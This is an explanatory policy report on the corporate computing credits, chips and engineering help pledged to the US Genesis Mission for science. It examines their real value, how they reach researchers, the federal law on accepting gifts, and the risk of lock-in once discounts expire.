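Renting out processors is less profitable than selling access to a model. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), the research firm New Street expects SpaceX's AI cloud business to have a long-run gross margin of 40–50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. At that margin, a dollar of cloud computing costs 50 to 60 cents to provide, although much of that goes on equipment the company would own anyway. The 40% in the example above is a reasonable guess for a cloud company with spare capacity, but too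 high for Anthropic.

The difference between cost and face value matters more because of tax. A US company can normally deduct what it spends on providing donated services, but generally not the value of the services themselves. In the example, deducting the $12 million cost at the 21% federal corporate rate would save the company about $2.5 million. Deducting the $30 million list price of the credits used would save $6.3 million, more than half of what the gift cost. The deduction for donated goods such as processors is usually limited to what the donor paid for them, but a more generous rule applies to some research equipment given to universities.

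Credits that come off the bill for an existing contract, as AWS's will, look more like a discount than a donation. A discount would normally reduce the company's reported revenue, and the company would have no separate gift to deduct.

### The shortage of computing

For most of 2026, AI companies wanted more computing than they could get. Google told Meta in March that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and Google was itself renting from SpaceX to keep up with demand, according to AI Central. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon would not be able to meet all demand in 2026 and expected the same in 2027, according to a second-hand report by IRIB News, *کمبود ظرفیت پردازشی؛ توسعه هوش مصنوعی کند میشود؟* (2026). If Jassy is right, AWS will be short of capacity for at least half the time its credits are available.

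Rental prices rose accordingly between January and late October, by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers were renewing contracts for old Hopper processors at up to twice the original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)).

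The market then softened suddenly. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described excess supply. An executive at one AI provider said some multi-year rents had dropped 30–40% within weeks, according to the summary in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese report. At an event for trading processor contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. SpaceX cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters by 20–35%. Contract prices for B300 systems fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many of those contracts.

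It is too early to say the shortage is over. NOWnews also reported a small rebound in prices, and most computing is sold under long private contracts that short-term prices do not affect. Musk, who both rents out processors and wants to rent more, said in early December that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 processors where network speed matters little. He said in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* that large, well-connected blocks were getting more expensive.

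If Musk is right, the easing helps most research groups, which need far fewer than 5,000 processors, but not anyone who wants to train a large scientific model from scratch. At $11 per processor per hour, $50 million would pay for 5,000 Blackwell processors for about 38 days, if a provider had that many free at once.

None of this guarantees scientists access to processors. Like the White House's announcement, AWS's page for its federal programmes offers only credits, training and technical advice, with no promise of reserved processors.

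The shortage also raises the results of both formulas. When computing is scarce and expensive elsewhere, credits are worth more to researchers and cost the donor more in lost sales. A company that wanted to limit its losses could approve projects slowly or put donated work behind paid work, and still say that it had honoured its pledge. When processors are idle, the company has good reason to be generous, but researchers can then rent computing cheaply from somebody else.

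### Pledges that last several years

The price of using AI models has fallen fast. Output as good as that of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.06 by late 2024, according to Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026). The price of matching the later GPT-4 has fallen about 300-fold since March 2023. Kress said token prices dropped by nearly 60% between May and November 2026, so the same credit bought almost two and a half times as many tokens in November as in May.

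The value of a multi-year pledge therefore depends heavily on whether the company promised dollars or tokens. Suppose a company announces $150 million over three years, and the price starts at $5 per million tokens and halves every year. If the company promised $50 million a year, researchers get 10 trillion tokens in the first year, 20 trillion in the second and 40 trillion in the third, a total of 70 trillion. The company could also announce $150 million if it promised 10 trillion tokens a year and valued them all at the starting price, but researchers would then get only 30 trillion tokens, worth $87.5 million at each year's prices.

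Because the credits are pledged in dollars, researchers would benefit from saving them for later years, when each dollar will buy more. Yearly expiry dates would prevent that.

The price of processor time moved in the opposite direction to the price of tokens for most of 2026, and was much less predictable. The investor Tunguz reported that the rental price of a B200 processor rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. According to *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?*, it peaked at $6.11 on 30 May and fell to $4.22 by 21 June. At those prices, $50 million would have bought 21.6 million hours in early March, 8.2 million on 30 May and 11.8 million on 21 June.

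Tokens could get cheaper while renting processors got more expensive because better models and software produce more tokens per processor hour. This helps a biologist who uses a finished model through an API, but not a physicist who rents processors to run a simulation and pays the higher rent.

How a swing in rental prices affects the physicist depends on how the donor sets its prices. If the donor's prices follow the market, a price rise reduces the number of hours the credit buys. If the donor keeps its list price fixed while everyone else charges more, the credit buys the same number of hours, and each hour is worth more. The ratio in the first formula can then rise above one, making the credit worth more than its face value, provided the donor has processors available.

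### Chips, software and engineers' time

The chipmakers' pledges, almost two-thirds of the total, are harder to value than cloud credits, and not only because the descriptions of what they include are vague.

Cloud providers meter the use of donated credits, so at the end of a project the bills show how many hours researchers used and at what price. Anyone with access to the bills can compare that price with a competitor's. Donated processors come with no such record, and their value depends mostly on how the recipient uses them. Suppose a processor is priced at $40,000. If a university keeps it busy 90% of the time for five years, the hardware works out at about $1 per hour of use, compared with about $3 if it is busy 30% of the time. The university also has to pay for electricity, cooling and staff, which a cloud credit would cover.

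But a donated processor can outlast the pledge, and old processors held their value well in 2026. Rental prices for the processor models that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tracked were 9% to 143% higher than steady depreciation over six years would imply, according to Asianet Newsable. In a shortage, a university might well prefer $1 million worth of its own processors to a $1 million credit with a company that has none available.

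The cost to the chipmaker is uncertain as well. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so on average it spent about 25 cents to make a dollar's worth of product. If its whole $1 billion pledge were hardware at normal selling prices, making it would cost roughly $250 million. But in July, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had sold out one essential manufacturing step until the end of the year, according to AI Central. While that lasts, every processor that Nvidia or AMD gives away is one that it cannot sell, and the cost is the full selling price. (Nvidia's revenue that quarter averaged almost $1.3 billion a day, so even the full price of its five-year pledge is less than one day's sales.)

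Engineers' time is the hardest part to check. In the July round, Microsoft pledged $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, plus $20 million in engineering services (*Powering America's Genesis Mission*, 2026), so a third of its pledge was people's time. An hour of that time can be valued in at least two ways, at the rate the company charges clients or at the engineer's salary, and the first may be several times the second. Good engineers could be worth more to a laboratory than the credits, especially if nobody there knows how to run large jobs in the cloud. But if they mainly help the laboratory move its work onto Microsoft's own products, part of the $20 million is effectively a sales expense.

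## How credits reach a researcher

By early December 2026, two months after the summit, neither the White House nor DOE had published a way for scientists to apply for the pledged credits. The White House had listed no OSTP announcement since October about distributing them. There was no public record of any of these credits reaching a researcher, although some may have gone out, since a company can add a balance to an agency's account without telling anyone else.

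On its way from a company to a scientist, a credit has to pass through roughly seven steps.

| Step | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Each company's total | Most delivery schedules |
| Agreement | General memorandums between DOE and most of the companies | Terms for the October credits |
| Call for proposals | An invitation from AWS for its own credits | A common call for all eleven companies |
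| Selection | DOE's rules for choosing research projects | Who chooses the projects that get credits |
| Account | AWS's procedure for federal agencies | Most other companies' procedures |
| Use | Some companies' standard terms | Any reserved processors |
| Report | A plan for the Consortium to track projects | The amount of credit delivered or used |

### Who decides

The Genesis Mission Consortium looks like the natural body to distribute the credits, since the companies made their pledges to it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as a "single, coordinated access point" for members and their resources. The consortium also promotes funding calls, arranges agreements and tracks projects.

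TechWerx, which connects DOE with outside partners, administers the Consortium. The research institute RTI International runs TechWerx. RTI's *Accelerating AI-Enabled Discovery to Deliver Real-World Impact* lists among its duties partnerships, working groups and subawards, which pass part of an award to another organisation. Subawards come closest to handing out credits, but neither DOE nor RTI has said that RTI chooses who gets the credits.

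Joining the Consortium also leaves the terms of a gift unsettled. RTI International expects members to work together under "future project agreements", which would have to specify how much computing a team gets, which data it may use and who owns the results. The memorandums from December 2025 are more general. OpenAI described its memorandum as a structured way to work with the department.

Without a common process, each company probably has a large say in who receives its credits. AWS already evaluates proposals itself in its ordinary research programme. A company knows which problems suit its products, but it has less reason than a scientific panel to support good work that has little promotional value. OpenAI has proposed a government alternative, a "National Frontier AI Access Allocation" for researchers at universities and elsewhere.

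The official totals don't show how much of the promised support has been delivered. In November, Gil said that the Mission's projects had "secured" $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In December, Nvidia gave the same figure for commitments from 70 partners, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

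The $2.5 billion figure is also too low if the July and October rounds were separate, because they would total at least $3.2 billion. Either the October total includes most of the July one, in which case there is less new money than the companies' own plans suggest, or the $2.5 billion leaves out some contributions.

### AWS: a contract first, then credits

AWS has published the clearest procedure, though there are two versions of it. In MeriTalk's account, agencies and their research partners propose projects, and the winners receive credits. AWS describes three steps on its page for all its federal accelerators:

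1. The agency must already have a contract that allows it to use AWS, either directly or through another supplier.
2. The agency certifies that it has completed certain "migration and/or modernization milestones".
3. AWS adds the credits to the agency's account the following month.

Both accounts could be right if AWS chooses projects first and releases credits later. But the milestones are an odd condition for a science programme. Migration means moving existing programs and data to the cloud, and modernisation means rewriting or updating them. An agency could do both without discovering anything. A laboratory with a good idea could not start on either without an AWS contract.

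Suppose a government laboratory wants to analyse genetic data. It moves its software to AWS under an existing contract, certifies the move in March and receives its credits in April. Until April, it has to pay for the move and any computing from its own budget. The credits therefore reward an agency for adopting AWS but help least with the cost of getting started.

AWS's February programme for the Genesis Mission is open to DOE facilities and laboratories, other federal science agencies, research institutions that work with the Mission, and companies that directly support it. AWS has not published a similar eligibility list for the October programme. A university researcher would probably need a federal agency as a partner. Without one, they could apply to AWS's ordinary programme, which is open to full-time faculty, research staff and graduate students.

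### OpenAI: free access and shared costs

OpenAI's July offer combined free access for some researchers with a 75% discount on API use for others.

If the discount is the same for every team, a team that spends $10,000 gets $40,000 of use. If the Mission's 297 projects shared the scheme's maximum of $10 million equally, each would get about $34,000 of use for $8,400, a small expense for most of them. OpenAI did not say whether there is a limit per team or what happens if researchers ask for more than the total.

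Asking researchers to pay something discourages them from claiming credits they don't need. It also favours groups with money to spare, and even a large discount doesn't help a student whose grant has run out. The free part of the offer avoids this problem, but someone has to pick the recipients. OpenAI did not publish how it would choose the researchers who get Codex or its biology model, and it named the subjects of its two large research campaigns itself.

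Academics outside the Mission have another route, the ChatGPT for Academic Researchers programme. OpenAI describes it as part of a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027, which also includes its Genesis work and a $50 million programme for research institutions. Subtracting the $50 million leaves a little over $200 million, almost the same as OpenAI's October pledge. This may be a coincidence, but if it is the same money, the pledge ends in 2027 and some of it may go to researchers with no connection to the Mission.

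### Companies as members of a research team

The Department of Energy's own funding call offers a different route, in which the company joins the project. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes two kinds of award. Phase I projects receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test whether AI gives them an advantage. Phase II projects receive roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years.

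A Phase I team needs members from two of three groups: DOE laboratories or facilities, industry, and universities or nonprofits. A Phase II team must include both a laboratory and a company. No team member, including the company, has to belong to the Consortium.

To meet the partnership requirement, a company must make an intellectual contribution that the proposal defines, even if it takes no DOE money. For example, its engineers might adapt a model to fusion data. Providing credits alone isn't enough. This arrangement demands more of the company than a donation would and is probably more useful, because the team gets people who know how to use the product.

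If the company does take DOE money for research, it has to pay at least 20% of its own costs. On a $100,000 research project, DOE would pay up to $80,000 and the company at least $20,000. For demonstration and commercial work the minimum is 50%, and that rule applies to every kind of organisation. Contributions in kind count, so a company may be able to cover its share with computing services.

DOE does not allow the same contribution to count towards two federal awards. But its April guidance does not cover the October pledges, so it is unclear whether a company could use the same credits to meet its cost share and fulfil its pledge.

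DOE also added the "availability of computational resources" to the factors it may consider when choosing projects. That could help a team that brings its own computing, but it could equally lead DOE to turn down a good project because the laboratories have no machine time left.

No other donor is known to use this route as much as Nvidia. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company is involved in more than 170 Phase I projects and all 14 Phase II projects, according to EconoTimes. That is over 60% of the Mission's portfolio. One of the projects is a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of the SPARC fusion device. Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads that project, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and its partners include Nvidia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

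DOE told applicants for the smaller Phase I projects to budget for July 2026 to March 2027, with a review after six months to decide which teams may seek Phase II money. Credits that arrive in January would come too late for most of the work under review. Phase II teams have three years, so they can plan around credits much more easily.

Teams that DOE turned down might also use donated computing. John Sarrao, director of SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, told ExecutiveGov that the laboratory would continue working with companies from its unsuccessful proposals. He suggested that interested companies contact the Consortium or SLAC's partnerships office. Credits would not replace the lost award because they can't pay salaries.

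### Time on a government machine

Researchers can also get large amounts of computing by applying for time on a government supercomputer, as they have long done. Applying is slower than opening a cloud account, but it is much clearer who makes the decisions.

Oak Ridge's new supercomputer, Lux, is the latest example. AMD directs interested researchers to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the machine and discusses with them what they need and how they can get access. Scientists can also ask the facility's specialists for help.

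Computer time is usually awarded in hours. The researcher submits a job, which runs when enough processors are free. The laboratory does not normally charge for research whose results will be public, so the researcher need not track a dollar balance or worry about rising rental prices. The queue can be long and unused hours may expire, but commercial customers cannot outbid the researcher for the processors.

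AMD helped to develop Lux but does not decide who uses it. Researchers apply to Oak Ridge for time on the machine. The choice of supplier still affects them, because programs written for Nvidia's processors often need changes before they run well on AMD's.

DOE is trying to connect such machines through the American Science Cloud, a shared system for computing, data and AI models. Its first funding round gave access to 342 organisations, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). Researchers are to get commercial software and foundation models as well as supercomputer time.

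This system could eventually handle donated credits too. By law it combines government, academic and private computing, as the Department of Energy explained when it asked laboratories to build it. The design that the Department of Energy (2026) presented in March includes a layer that checks users' identities and manages their allocations. A researcher could then apply once and receive access to Lux or a commercial cloud, whichever suits the project. The department has not said that the October credits will work this way.

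### The NAIRR Pilot

The government has already run a programme much like this one. Congress ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in a 2020 law, and NSF launched the NAIRR Pilot in January 2024 to give researchers and teachers access to computing and data.

The pilot pooled public supercomputers with donations from companies. Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. AWS, another contributor, lists datasets, models, training and user support among the pilot's resources. Researchers described their project and requested resources from a catalogue on a common website, so they did not have to negotiate with each donor separately. Reviewers then matched suitable projects with available resources.

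In May 2024 the pilot announced its first 35 projects. Of these, 27 received time on NSF-funded machines and eight on DOE machines, so the pilot began with public computers rather than the companies' gifts. By 2025 it had supported several hundred projects.

*Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI* (Duffy and Elbaum, 2025) reports that the NAIRR-supported National Center for Supercomputing Applications gave thousands of researchers at 200 universities access to computing, data and software for $10 million a year. The figure probably excludes much of the cost of buying the machines, but it suggests that a small permanent budget can reach a lot of people.

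It is harder to say how far demand exceeded supply, because a list of successful projects leaves out applicants the pilot turned down and researchers who never applied. The Genesis Mission gives a rough idea of demand for AI research support more broadly. DOE received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, about one for every 17. Those teams wanted money as well as computing, so the ratio for credits alone could be quite different.

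The Trump administration kept the pilot. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building on the pilot's partnerships with companies, and NSF then announced an operations centre for a longer-lasting NAIRR, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR formally, passed the committee in 2024, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025. The committee still listed it as a proposal in January 2026.

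The bill would give researchers a permanent place to apply, but the amount of computing available would still depend on what donors chose to give each year. Duffy and Elbaum argued that this dependence on voluntary contributions from agencies and companies was a fatal weakness.

NSF and Nvidia took a simpler approach for one large project. NSF promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit building open AI models for science. Settling the recipient and purpose at the start works for a single project, but not for thousands of researchers with different needs.

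### Security approval and restricted data

Many government scientists can use their credits only if their agency has approved the service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the government's standard security review for cloud services. The provider documents its protections, an assessor tests them, and the agency then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its data.

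Approval applies to a particular service and level of risk, so approval of one product does not cover everything a company sells. A new AI model may be available to the public well before the government version includes it. Pooled computing, which National Compute sells, may be harder to get approved, because if a job can run on several suppliers' machines, all of them must meet the agency's requirements.

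A university working with its own data usually does not need FedRAMP approval, even if a federal grant pays for the research. University researchers may therefore be able to use credits sooner than scientists at the agencies the pledges are meant to help.

Using the Mission's own platform involves another check. In March, a group from across the Department of Energy was still working out how to secure the platform and vet its users, according to the department.

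Some data cannot go to an ordinary cloud service. The Mission's Challenges include nuclear weapons components and long-running health studies. Weapons data may be classified, and participants in health studies may have allowed researchers to use their records only under certain conditions. Researchers cannot use API credits for such work if each request would send the data to the company's servers.

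One solution is to run the model where the data is stored. OpenAI has installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use across the NNSA laboratories. Another solution is to let several institutions analyse their data jointly while each keeps its own copy. When the Consortium launched, FedScoop reported that it planned to work on this "federated" sharing and on rules for handling data.

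Laboratories can also run open models, which anyone can download and adapt, on their own machines. Gil wants to use open models widely, mainly to save money, but with outside providers running them. He estimated that about 75% of the tokens used by the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers would have to come from open models, according to EconoTimes. If so, credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models could cover only about a quarter of that use. Credits for general cloud computing would be more flexible, because a laboratory could use them to run an open model of its choice.

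Political disputes can also block a service. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department led to a government-wide ban, and in March 2026 DOE was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the company's technology, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. By October, the White House was welcoming Anthropic's credits for more than 15 agencies.

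The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was still in force in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Defense Department scientists take part in the Mission but probably can't use the Claude credits.

### Moving the data and finding the staff

A petabyte of data takes about 22 hours to move over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed, and more than nine days over a 10-gigabit one. Moving the 150 petabytes in the NASA and DOE project would take about 139 days over the faster connection, so it would make more sense to do most of that work where the data already are.

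Storage can also use up a credit while no research is happening. At hypothetical prices of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage and 5 cents per gigabyte for transfer, a petabyte would cost $20,000 a month to store and another $50,000 to move out. A team that budgets only for processor time could run out of credit with its data still in the provider's cloud.

Somebody also has to prepare the data, adapt the programs and notice when an expensive job has gone wrong. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, nine months of their time would take 20–30% of a Phase I award. AWS offers training and advice from its specialists, and Nvidia's pledge includes staff and expertise. These help, but an outside adviser is unlikely to know a laboratory's instruments or the faults in its data. National laboratories often have their own computing staff, while a small university group may have only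 one doctoral student who is good with computers and will find it much harder to turn the same credit into research.

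## The law on gifts to agencies and what the companies gain

A federal agency may accept free goods and services from a company only where a law permits it. Congress decides what each agency may spend, and an agency that took such gifts could run a larger programme than Congress had approved. Lawyers call this augmenting an appropriation. It is unclear which law would allow agencies to accept most of the October pledges.

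### The Antideficiency Act

The rule against augmentation follows from the Constitution, which gives Congress control of federal spending, and from a law that requires officials to deposit money they receive in the Treasury. If Congress gives an agency $10 million for computing and a company adds $5 million in credits, the agency has a $15 million programme, a third of which Congress did not approve.

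The Antideficiency Act also bars officials from spending, or committing the government to spend, more than Congress has appropriated. They may not accept "voluntary services" either, unless another law allows it or an emergency threatens life or property. An official who breaks the act knowingly and wilfully can face up to two years in prison, though prosecutions are practically unheard of.

The ban on voluntary services exists mainly to stop people from working for an agency without a contract and later demanding payment. Since a 1913 Attorney General's opinion, government lawyers have read it as not covering services that the giver agrees in advance to provide for free. A company that wants to lend its engineers to an agency can therefore avoid the ban by signing a short written agreement, but the agency still has to show that it isn't augmenting its budget.

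Free services can also expose agencies to large bills. Many online services require users to cover the provider's legal losses without limit. In 2012 the Justice Department concluded that an official with contracting power who agrees to such a clause violates the Antideficiency Act, because the possible bill is unlimited. Procurement rules have since made these clauses unenforceable in federal contracts. AWS's ordinary research programme charges users automatically after their credit runs out, which could cause a similar problem if a government scientist left a large job running.

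### Gift powers at DOE, NSF and NIH

Congress has given many agencies the power to accept gifts, but the wording varies:

- The Energy Secretary may accept gifts of property that help the department's work, under the 1977 law that created DOE.
- NSF may accept donated money for its general purposes, acquire property by gift and use the services of unpaid volunteers.
- The health secretary may accept gifts, including some with conditions attached, for the work of the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. Congress also set up a separate nonprofit, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, to raise private money for NIH research.

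Congress wrote these laws long before anyone sold computing credits. A donated processor is clearly property, so DOE could accept one from AMD or Nvidia without much difficulty. A credit is harder to classify because it resembles a gift card, which is a kind of property, but also a promise of future services, since the holder often can't transfer it and the company may be able to cancel it. Engineers' time is a service. DOE's gift power seems to fit the chipmakers' pledges better than those of the AI developers, if the chipmakers give hardware.

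Universities can accept gifts more easily, because the rules on augmentation and voluntary services apply only to the federal government. The government owns DOE's 17 national laboratories, but universities, nonprofits and companies operate 16 of them under contract. Whether a gift to one of those 16 counts as a gift to DOE depends on the operator's contract and on who ends up owning the gift.

### Agreements that can replace a gift

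DOE's December 2025 memorandums of understanding cover seven of the eleven October donors. These statements of intent cannot give an agency a legal power it lacks, and neither can the president's order, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is more useful. Since 1986, these agreements have allowed federal laboratories to accept money, staff, services and property from a partner in joint research. The laboratory can contribute any of these except money. The law explicitly covers services, so a company could provide credits under a CRADA whether or not they count as property. But a CRADA needs a defined research project, so it is a clumsy way to give thousands of scientists access to a chatbot.

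DOE can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which are neither ordinary contracts nor grants. It uses these for Genesis awards, and *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (Department of Energy, 2026) shows the terms. An agreement is valid only if a DOE agreements officer and the recipient both sign it. In an interview for *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, described the Mission as combining such agreements with CRADAs and a partnership intermediary, an outside body that connects an agency with companies. TechWerx, which runs the Consortium, is a partnership intermediary. DOE expects the Consortium to "execute agreements", according to MeriTalk.

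AWS has the simplest solution. It will apply its credits to contracts that agencies already hold, as MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reported. Such a credit is in effect a discount on spending that the agency already had authority for, so the gift laws hardly matter. The legal form of the other ten donors' October pledges is not publicly known, and no CRADA, other transaction agreement or formal acceptance of a gift is known to cover them.

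### Whether the pledges bind anyone

The companies probably aren't legally bound to deliver the credits, at least until somebody signs a more specific agreement. American courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift, because the recipient gives nothing in return. Exceptions include cases where someone reasonably relied on the promise and lost money. A university that hired three programmers because a company had promised it credits might have a case, but a general pledge to a national programme is a weak basis for one.

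The companies also avoided firm commitments. Nvidia warned investors that its plans were not guarantees, and AWS promised "up to" $50 million. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with access to Claude, and described the next stage as "potential future arrangements". The Department of Energy called the July contributions "reported commitments". By its own terms, the president's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a scientist who never receives a credit cannot sue under it.

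Even a signed agreement may be easy to leave. One of DOE's sample agreements for Genesis awards lets either side withdraw on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

Reputation is a stronger reason for the companies to deliver, since most of them want federal business. But it motivates them only if people can see what they have delivered. The order required Energy Secretary Wright to report to the president by 24 November 2026 on subjects including the scope and results of partnerships with companies, but it does not require him to publish the report.

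### Intellectual property, data and vetting

The order leaves DOE to decide who owns the results. Wright must set "clear policies" on ownership, licences, trade secrets and commercial use, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments, according to the text in the Federal Register.

Rights to those discoveries could be hard to divide. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes a new battery material, a robot at a national laboratory makes it, and a university chemist works out why it performs well. US patent law recognises only humans as inventors, so supplying the agent does not make the company an inventor. The company could still have negotiated a licence to the material in return for its help, and the laboratory and university would need to know that before they started.

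Under DOE's sample agreements for projects it funds, team members negotiate among themselves how to divide rights to "AI artifacts", a term that covers datasets, code, model weights, prompts and outputs. The award holder guarantees that it has the rights to whatever it uses. DOE gets unlimited rights to some of the results, so it can publish them or let others use them for any purpose, but the team can ask DOE to protect other data.

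Prompts and outputs would be valuable to an AI developer because they record how expert scientists use a model, where it fails and how they correct it.

The order also requires "uniform and stringent" rules for outsiders who use federal data, models or computers, and strict vetting of the people involved. In the sample agreements, DOE excludes foreign entities unless it grants a waiver. Companies controlled by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus cannot take part, and the work must normally happen in the United States. Key researchers must disclose their other funding and foreign connections. If DOE decides after a security review that someone is too risky, there is no appeal. The law firm Carlton Fields warned businesses to expect expensive security obligations and limits on what they can own.

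These terms apply to Genesis award winners, and it is unclear how many would apply to a company that only adds credits to a researcher's account. The company might handle the same data in either case, since API requests go to its servers. Federal purchasing rules from 2025 require contracts to bar AI suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. A donated service should carry the same condition, but if there is no contract, someone has to add it separately.

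### What the companies may gain

Sengupta said that companies were contributing to the Mission in the hope of later income. They make an investment, he said, "and then the revenue will flow." Thoughtworks was not a member at the time, so this is an outsider's view, and he also thought the arrangement was less about money than about building something together. Still, future sales are the most obvious benefit, because a laboratory that has spent three years building its research around one company's products is likely to become a paying customer.

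Federal sales are currently a small part of some donors' revenue. Federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to CoinGape's report on the company's IPO filing. At Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue rate, 1% would be about $500 million a year, ten times the yearly average of its pledge. Anthropic would therefore need little extra business to cover the cost of the credits.

The companies will also train researchers to use their products. Scientists often keep using the tools they learned on, including when they change jobs or teach students. A graduate student who learns to write programs for Nvidia's processors may still choose them 20 years later at a company that pays full price.

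Working with federal scientists could help the companies improve their products. Anthropic said in its December announcement that it would use what it learns from working with DOE to develop its AI tools. Even without training a model on government data, engineers can learn what to fix by watching where physicists struggle with a product.

The government's goodwill is harder to measure than these other benefits, but it may be worth more to companies of this size, because the government controls chip exports, writes AI rules and approves power lines for data centres. Anthropic has a particular reason to want that goodwill, since its IPO filing listed its relations with the US government as a business risk.

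The credits can still be useful to scientists despite these motives. But the motives suggest that companies will prefer to support work that could lead to sales, and that what happens when the credits run out matters to both sides.

### The $1 offers of ChatGPT and Claude

AI companies have offered agencies discounts before. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for each agency to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025). The normal government price was $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would pay $1 instead of $191,000.

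Anthropic made its own $1 offer within days and extended it to Congress and the courts, according to Observer's *The A.I. Arms Race Hits Washington* (2025). Reports disagree about whether Claude cost $1 per agency or $1 per user, but it was almost free either way. Google then charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

The offers spread AI quickly. GSA credits its AI agreements with $1.4 billion in savings and wider access for about 3.5 million federal employees. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* mistook this access for use when it reported that 3.5 million employees had used ChatGPT. OpenAI counted just over 1 million users across federal, state and local government.

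The savings figure has the same weakness as the face value of a credit, because many of the 3.5 million employees would never have had a paid subscription. At $191 each, ChatGPT subscriptions for all of them would have cost about $670 million, less than half of what GSA says it saved, so GSA must have counted several products per person or used higher prices.

In August 2026, GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said that prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*). Two of the three prices rose within about two months.

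| Product | Promotional price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency per year | 50% off token use from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency or per user, until 31 October 2026 | 40% off token use |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended to 28 February 2027 |

Agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude by the token, with no minimum purchase. Google has extended its offer twice, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. GSA's own AI platform, USAi, used to be free but now charges agencies a platform fee plus usage costs, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

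The agencies' total bills under the new prices are not public. Before the $1 offer, agencies paid $191 per employee for a year's subscription. At a 50% discount, that amount buys $382 worth of tokens at standard prices, so an agency pays more than it did for subscriptions if its average employee uses more than about $32 worth a month.

A few heavy users can push an agency well past that point. Suppose 950 of an agency's 1,000 employees each use $20 worth of tokens a month, and the other 50 run AI agents and use $1,500 worth each, the cap Uber set for its staff. After the discount, the agency would pay $564,000 a year, almost three times the cost of the old subscriptions, and the 50 heavy users would account for 80% of it. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites warnings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester that token pricing makes budgets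 hard to predict for reasons like this. Scientists who use agents to write code and analyse data will probably be among the heavy users.

The products improved a lot in that year, and an agent that does a day's programming is worth more than the chatbot of August 2025. The new prices are also real discounts. But an agency that had budgeted $1 for 2027 has to find the rest of the money, and under OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* each agency funds its own order.

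Genesis researchers could face the same change on a larger scale. OpenAI's discount and AWS's three federal credit programmes all end on 31 December 2028. Unless the companies renew their offers, a laboratory that depends on both would have to pay full price for its model and cloud computing from the next day.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is the cost of changing suppliers once work depends on one supplier's products. A research group that switches may have to rewrite programs for another maker's processors, move its data out of a cloud, or recheck that an AI agent gives reliable results with a different model. If switching would cost the group $200,000, its supplier can charge almost $200,000 more than a competitor before the group has a financial reason to leave.

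Free credits can create this problem without anyone intending it. A group with free credits has no reason to compare prices at the start, as a group that pays for computing must. By the time the credits run out, it may have built three years of work on the donor's products.

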